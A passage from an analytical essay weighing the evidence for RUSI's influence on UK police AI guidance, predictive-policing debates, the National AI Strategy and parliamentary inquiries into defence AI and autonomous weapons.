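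The most detailed borrowing in the 2021 guidance, ALGO-CARE, came from one of RUSI's authors but not from RUSI's research for the CDEI, which complicates the credit due to RUSI. Oswald was at the University of Winchester in 2018, and she and her co-authors published ALGO-CARE before the CDEI commissioned RUSI. One co-author, Sheena Urwin, had written a Cambridge thesis on the accuracy of Durham's tool.

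RUSI had made two of its main recommendations before the CDEI paid for the study. In September 2018 it published a report by Babuta, Oswald and Christine Rinik on machine learning and police decisions. The report recommended new guidance and an expanded role for the inspectorate in checking that forces complied, according to Police Professional's *Police machine learning may have ‘unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate’*. In 2020 the CDEI's chairman, Roger Taylor, called national guidelines "as suggested by Rusi" crucial, according to Research Live's *Data and AI rules needed for policing*. But the CDEI had been planning its own guidance since 2019. RUSI may have persuaded the CDEI, or the CDEI may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it.

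### Police guidance since 2021

The police chiefs' first common statement on AI shows no visible influence from RUSI. In September 2023, all members of the NPCC endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*. The NPCC cites only one source on the page that introduces the covenant, and it is not by RUSI. Anyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give "due regard" to the covenant's principles. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* lists these as lawfulness, transparency, explainability, responsibility, accountability and robustness. Most public bodies that write about AI ethics list similar principles, so the overlap with RUSI's concerns is weak evidence of influence. Chief constables and police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding the covenant, whereas RUSI had wanted an outside inspector.

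In June 2025 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published more detailed guidance. It included two sets of "authorised professional practice", one on data ethics and one on data-driven technologies, and advice on building AI tools. The College adapted the diagram in its *Data-driven technologies* (2025) from the CDEI's 2021 guidance, and its advice on setting up a working group closely follows the CDEI's. The College does not name RUSI in its overview of either set of practice, and any influence RUSI had on the College probably came through the CDEI.

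The new guidance matches some of RUSI's recommendations. The College helped produce national guidance, although RUSI had expected the NPCC and the Home Office to lead. According to the College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025), forces should check new tools with several NPCC committees, and the people in charge of analytics must attend a national network that sets standards. The network resembles the coordinating group that RUSI proposed.

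The College tells each force to keep an "internal list" of its tools, whereas RUSI wanted one catalogue for the whole country. In 2021 the CDEI had suggested that forces publish a register and disclose the details of particularly high-risk projects unless secrecy was necessary. The College asks for that disclosure "where appropriate".

The police have moved closer to RUSI's position on ethics committees. In 2021 the CDEI thought most projects would not need a specialist data ethics committee. In *Governance* (2025), the College of Policing wrote that forces should not deploy AI without ethical scrutiny, and "strongly encouraged" independent committees for high-risk tools. It wants police and crime commissioners to convene them, as the West Midlands commissioner had already done. Oswald's influence is again easier to show than RUSI's. She chaired the West Midlands committee while writing RUSI's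 papers, a role RUSI disclosed, and the College links to a 2024 study of ethical review by her and others.

The Home Office has a Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee, which can advise policing bodies on technology and data when they ask. RUSI had wanted a different body, an outside group to serve the inspectorate. Five years after RUSI called for national guidance, The Police Foundation, another think tank, proposed stronger measures in *Policing and artificial intelligence* (2025), including a national ethical framework and a national commission on police technology.

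### Whether to regulate predictive policing or ban it

In *Technology Rules?* (March 2022), its report on new technologies in the justice system, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended going further than guidance. Like RUSI, it found that responsibility for these technologies was scattered and unclear, but it wanted legislation, a national body to certify tools before the police used them, and a compulsory register of algorithms. The government rejected most of these recommendations later that year, arguing that existing law and oversight provided enough checks. RUSI's proposals had been easier to accept because they needed no new law. In 2019, Babuta and Oswald had called the possible need for legislation "crucial" but put it outside the scope of their paper.

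Liberty's *Policing by Machine* (2019), which Babuta and Oswald cited, called on police forces to give up predictive policing, and Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) called for a ban. Both organisations argue that police records reflect discriminatory policing and that software trained on them will repeat it.

RUSI's own work contains much of the best evidence for a ban. If police records are skewed, a force that checks its software against later records may only confirm the skew. If officers intervene whenever a score is high, the force can't find out whether the score was right. RUSI's approach depends on evaluation, which may therefore be impossible for the tools that matter most, those that score individuals. This argument is weaker for mapping burglaries, which victims usually report, than for mapping drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

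Campaigners for a ban can also cite the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, which gave people automated risk scores based on police information. Amnesty found that 78% of those listed were black and that 40% had a harm score of zero, according to Computer Weekly's *Police use of algorithms needs stronger safeguards to prevent bias, report says*. In 2018, seven years after the Met began using the Matrix, the data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law. StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, responded to the College's draft practice by arguing that transparency reports and evaluations do not correct unrepresentative data. Privacy International doubted that more guidance would help, because forces did not appear to be following the laws the College listed, which already applied to them.

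The first argument for regulating police algorithms instead of banning them is that police must decide where to patrol and whom to watch with or without software. An officer's judgement draws on the same history as the data, and one officer told Babuta and Oswald that professional judgement "might just be another word for bias". They cited reviews showing that statistical forecasts beat unstructured judgement under controlled conditions, including when assessing offenders. An auditor can also compare a tool's scores by race, which is much harder to do with officers' hunches. A ban would also have to define which tools it covers, and many police tools sort cases by priority without predicting that anyone in particular will commit a crime. RUSI wanted to rename them "classification and prioritisation systems" for that reason, though the new name also makes them sound less troubling.

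RUSI and the campaign groups Liberty and Amnesty are closer on the facts than their conclusions suggest. Babuta and Oswald accepted that a force might have no lawful basis for using a tool it could not show to be effective, and warned that work on "fixing" bias could distract from whether to use such a system at all. But the CDEI had commissioned them to inform a code for using these tools, so the question of a ban was marginal from the start. The main disagreement is over what should happen while the evidence is missing, with RUSI willing to let forces run controlled trials and the campaigners wanting them to stop using the tools.

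RUSI's position depends on someone being able to enforce controls on police algorithms, so it asked for inspections and a national catalogue. Under the College of Policing's 2025 guidance, independent scrutiny of AI is advisory, and the chief constable makes the final decision.

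## The Integrated Review, national AI strategy and evidence to Parliament

National strategies have far more contributors than a GCHQ paper or a police code, so their contents are harder to trace to one think tank. The Integrated Review, the government's review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, came out in March 2021, a few weeks after GCHQ's paper on AI ethics. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the review treated national excellence in AI as central to making the UK a "Science and Technology Superpower" by 2030, and identified rapid technological change as a critical strategic challenge. In a 2021 command paper, the ministry warned that future conflicts might be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy of the AI solutions employed". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had announced a Defence AI Centre in November 2020.

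RUSI's researchers could have influenced the review, because Babuta and colleagues had published their GCHQ-funded report eleven months earlier. But the report was mainly about privacy, prediction and the oversight of intelligence agencies, whereas the AI themes that the ministry picked out from the review were scientific power and competition between states. Many governments already believed that AI mattered to national power, so the review's drafters did not need RUSI to tell them. A direct link between RUSI's work and the review's passages on AI is unproven. Anything RUSI's researchers wrote about the review after March 2021 came too late to shape it but could have affected later strategies.

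### The Wilton Park workshops

RUSI makes a more definite claim about the government's next AI plan. It ran a series of workshops on future AI strategy with Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency that hosts policy discussions. RUSI's *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy* describes the workshops as bringing together senior officials from across Whitehall. GCHQ and the CDEI supported the project, and Babuta and Janjeva worked on it, so the sponsors and researchers were largely the same as for the GCHQ study.

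The officials were meant to share what they had learned from developing and using AI in different areas of policy. They also discussed how to combine the government's guidance on AI into one strategy for the whole public sector, and how AI could make the UK more resilient and contribute to security in Europe and the North Atlantic.

In 2021 the government announced a plan to make the UK a global centre for developing, selling and adopting responsible AI. RUSI wrote that its workshops were "likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of this plan, but did not name a decision that the workshops had changed or quote an official who credited them.

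The claim about timing is doubtful because others were also publicly calling for a national AI strategy. The AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised ministers, had recommended one in January 2021. Officials who attended RUSI's workshops may have helped persuade ministers, but ministers had other reasons to act when they did.

In September 2021 the government published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". It was largely about the economy, including research, investment and the spread of AI through industry. RUSI's workshops had concentrated on how government should develop and use AI, which was only part of the strategy's subject. The workshops and the strategy also shared the general aim of a single national plan, although defence got a separate strategy the following year.

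At Wilton Park, RUSI convened officials more than it advised them. Many of the ideas presumably came from the participants, while RUSI and its partners set the agenda and organised the workshops. Getting departments to talk to one another can change policy without producing any wording that can be traced to those discussions. The workshops may well have helped in this way, but the public evidence shows only that this is possible, not that it is "likely".

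### The Defence AI Strategy and the QinetiQ paper

In its Defence AI Strategy, published on 15 June 2022, the Ministry of Defence promised to make the armed forces "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, support the British defence AI industry, and influence how other countries develop the technology. About a week later, RUSI and the British defence company QinetiQ released *Trust in AI: Rethinking Future Command*, a paper on using AI to help commanders make decisions.

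Paul O'Neill, RUSI's director of military sciences, said that most discussion of military AI focused on technology, and that the paper was meant to correct this by considering people and organisations. It proposed a five-part framework for developing trust in AI among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. It also identified subjects for more research, such as the size and structure of military headquarters, the education of commanders and how troops train alongside AI.

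Given the dates, officials cannot have read the paper before writing the strategy. QinetiQ announced the paper as a contribution to debate about what defence would need to do to become "genuinely 'AI ready'", a phrase from the strategy. In the strategy, the ministry had already promised to train leaders, change its culture and combine people with machines in teams. O'Neill and his co-author, Christina Balis of QinetiQ, could have discussed these ideas with officials while both texts were in draft. It is just as plausible that they and the officials took the ideas from the same long-running discussion among defence specialists.

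QinetiQ sells training, so it also had a commercial interest in the subject. Balis was its campaign director for training and mission rehearsal, and the paper called for work on how to "optimise and transform" military training. The recommendation may be sound, but QinetiQ was likely to make it anyway.

### What parliamentary evidence is worth

Select committees are groups of MPs or peers that examine policy. A committee chooses a subject and calls for written evidence, which almost anyone may send. It then invites a smaller number of people to answer questions and may appoint specialist advisers. Its report contains conclusions and recommendations, usually with footnotes to the evidence. The government replies in writing but does not have to agree, and it rejected most of what a Lords committee recommended on police technology in 2022.

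A written submission therefore shows only that somebody wanted to be heard, while an invitation to speak shows some interest from the committee. A citation is better evidence of influence, but committees cite think tanks for background statistics and for arguments they reject, as well as for proposals they support. The most convincing evidence is a recommendation that closely follows one witness's suggestion, especially if nobody else suggested the same thing.

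All-party parliamentary groups are much less formal. MPs and peers who share an interest run them, often with an outside organisation as secretariat. The government does not have to respond to their reports. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, provides the secretariat for the group on AI, whose supporters in 2022 included Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PwC.

### RUSI's evidence to the all-party group

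Sidharth Kaushal, a RUSI research fellow, spoke about autonomous weapons to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence on 7 September 2022. The group's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) prints his evidence in full. The other five speakers were the Bishop of Oxford, a researcher from the defence software company Rebellion Defence, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, and Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

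Kaushal considered what AI would do on the battlefield and largely left the ethics to others. He doubted that it would soon transform warfare. In the 1990s and 2000s, many analysts had expected computers and sensors to make the battlefield transparent, but weaker opponents hid in cities and stronger ones learned to jam the networks. He expected AI to do supporting jobs for about ten years, much as drones in Ukraine were then finding targets for ordinary artillery. He expected more substantial changes after that.

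Kaushal also expected cheap autonomous weapons to appear in large numbers. The Houthis in Yemen had already shown the advantage of using many cheap weapons against Saudi Arabia, whose air defences cost far more than the drones they shot down. Since Russia and other states could jam the links between a weapon and its operator, armies had a strong reason to build weapons that worked without an operator. He accepted that this incentive conflicted with the ethical concerns other speakers had raised.

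Better sensors might also tempt a country to strike first, if each side knew where the other's forces were. But Kaushal pointed out that more information does not always help. The American analyst Roberta Wohlstetter had found that defenders in surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor had plenty of warning signs but could not pick them out from everything else. Opponents could make this worse by feeding an AI system bad data in peacetime.

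Little of this appears in the group's six recommendations. The group called for a clear definition of autonomous weapons, British leadership on international standards, human control and responsible development. In one recommendation, it warned that surprise would make the weapons less effective. This resembles Kaushal's point about deception, but the wording is closer to the evidence of Yusef, who had argued that programmers can prepare a machine for only so many situations. The group reported Kaushal's doubts about a military revolution as one side of a disagreement.

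### The Lords inquiry into autonomous weapons

Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chaired that meeting, then suggested a full Lords inquiry into the subject. The House of Lords set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, and he was a member. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and submitted written evidence.

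It is uncertain whether RUSI took part in the inquiry by the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records one session with witnesses from Palantir, King's College London, RAND Europe and the technology company Fujitsu. UK Parliament lists speakers from Chatham House, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the UN's disarmament office at another session. RUSI had no witness at either, and neither of the two specialist advisers whom the committee's chair named in Hansard (2024) came from RUSI. It could still have contributed at another session or in writing.

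Three of the people who had spoken alongside Kaushal did give evidence to Parliament. Taddeo and Coyle appeared at one session, and Yusef spoke to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June 2023. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore spoke both alongside Kaushal and in Parliament.

The all-party group's first recommendation was for a definition of autonomous weapons. It reported that its speakers agreed on the need for one, though Kaushal did not mention it in his printed evidence. In December 2023 the Lords committee recommended that the government adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons "without further delay". The government refused. The Ministry of Defence argued in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons,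 which it called a threat to British defence interests.

The government accepted other points, including that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training. But it had published its commitment to human involvement before the inquiry began, so its agreement does not show that the committee persuaded it.

Drone Wars UK's claim to have influenced the Lords report looks much like RUSI's claims elsewhere. It wrote that the committee had echoed concerns it had raised repeatedly. It also said it had long called for more openness about the ministry's AI ethics panel, which the committee recommended. Other witnesses may have made the same points. Drone Wars UK also thought pressure from the committee "may well have been an influence" on Britain's support for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Britain gave that support in November 2023, before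 the committee reported, so any pressure must have come from the hearings.

Campaigners had less reason to be comfortable with the committee than RUSI would have had. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) placed the committee's members at "the core of the UK's political and security establishment" and called their report "hardly radical", but found several of the recommendations useful. A group without RUSI's connections could evidently see its concerns reflected in an official report, although it could not get the government to accept the definition or a treaty.

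### The Commons inquiry into defence AI

RUSI took part in the Commons Defence Committee's inquiry into defence AI. A sub-committee began the inquiry in December 2023, and the full committee finished it after the 2024 election interrupted the work. The committee's report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), lists 22 written submissions, including one from Trevor Taylor, director of RUSI's Defence, Industries and Society Programme. The report's footnotes do not cite his submission. None of the eleven people who gave oral evidence came from RUSI.

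The committee made far more use of RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND. It cited RAND Europe's written evidence on the strength of Britain's AI sector, and cited its representative James Black on procurement, software contracts and poor coordination between the armed services. The committee also described a separate RAND paper's proposal for multinational research centres under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, and then recommended that the government consider such centres.

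Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal and senior fellow at the think tank Policy Exchange, also seems to have influenced a recommendation. He told MPs that if one person were responsible for AI across defence, it should be the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces. The committee recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it. Both examples are better evidence of influence on a committee than any RUSI has from this inquiry. The government replied in April 2025, according to the inquiry's publication list, UK Parliament's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2023).

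In 2022 Kaushal argued that jamming would push armies towards autonomous weapons. The committee made a related point in its report, but cited Reuters instead of Kaushal. By then observers could see the effect in Ukraine, where, the committee reported, some Ukrainian drones used AI to find and attack targets when jamming cut them off from their pilots.

The government had meanwhile reached a position that partly resembled Kaushal's. Its 2024 reply to the Lords said that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. It also wanted to keep its freedom to develop weapons, because hostile states had made no similar promises about human control. Kaushal had also seen a conflict between military need and ethics, but his reason was jamming, while the government emphasised the setting and the conduct of hostile states. He may have helped some parliamentarians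 understand the problem, but these documents contain no evidence that he changed the policy.

The committee's conclusions also overlap with the paper by RUSI and QinetiQ. The committee found that defence was not yet "AI ready", called for a change of culture and recommended more teaching about AI in military education. It supported its argument about culture with evidence from Stringer and from companies such as Adarga, Anduril and Palantir. The Ministry of Defence had itself promised cultural change and training in 2022, but the committee complained that the ministry had not done enough.

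The inquiry's subject favoured industry. Companies sent half of the written submissions and employed five of the eleven oral witnesses. The committee deliberately left the ethics of autonomous weapons to the Lords, which helps to explain why neither Drone Wars UK nor Amnesty was on the list. RUSI did not have this disadvantage, because Taylor's programme studied the defence industry. Even if the Defence Committee was already a member of RUSI during the inquiry, this did not lead it to rely on RUSI's evidence.

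### Evidence and reviews in 2025 and 2026

RUSI was also absent from two later discussions in Parliament. On 8 September 2025, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence discussed military uses of AI again. Its *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) lists six speakers, including a Polish minister, an RAF officer, the head of Adarga and an ethicist from King's College London. On 3 February 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee held a single session on the future of warfare. Its *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026) names the witnesses as Stringer, the historian Sir Hew Strachan and Keith Dear, who runs the company Cassi and had sent written evidence to the AI inquiry.

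| | All-party group, 2022 | Commons AI inquiry, 2023–25 | All-party group, 2025 | Defence Committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI | Spoke | Wrote, not cited | Absent | Absent |
| RAND Europe | Absent | Wrote and spoke, often cited | Absent | Absent |
| Policy Exchange | Absent | Spoke, cited | Absent | Spoke |
| King's College London | Absent | Provided the specialist adviser | Spoke | Absent |
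| Adarga | Absent | Wrote, cited | Spoke | Absent |
| Amnesty International | Spoke | Absent | Absent | Absent |

These are only a few of the times Parliament discussed defence and AI, and RUSI's researchers may have given evidence at others. On this record, though, RUSI gave evidence on military AI occasionally and had less visible effect on the Commons inquiry than RAND Europe or Policy Exchange.

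RUSI's part in the government's recent reviews is unclear. The prime minister launched the Strategic Defence Review in July 2024, and it was published in June 2025. Its terms of reference did not mention AI by name but covered the "rapid and consistent application of Digital Age technologies", and the Defence Committee urged ministers to use the review to make AI a normal part of defence. RUSI was by then studying some of the same problems. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* lists work on identifying targets, integrating AI into defence systems and detecting insider threats, and describes its researchers as assessing how well British and international AI strategies work. Such assessment could mean advising officials while they write a strategy or criticising it afterwards, but only advice given before the 2025 review was published could have influenced it.
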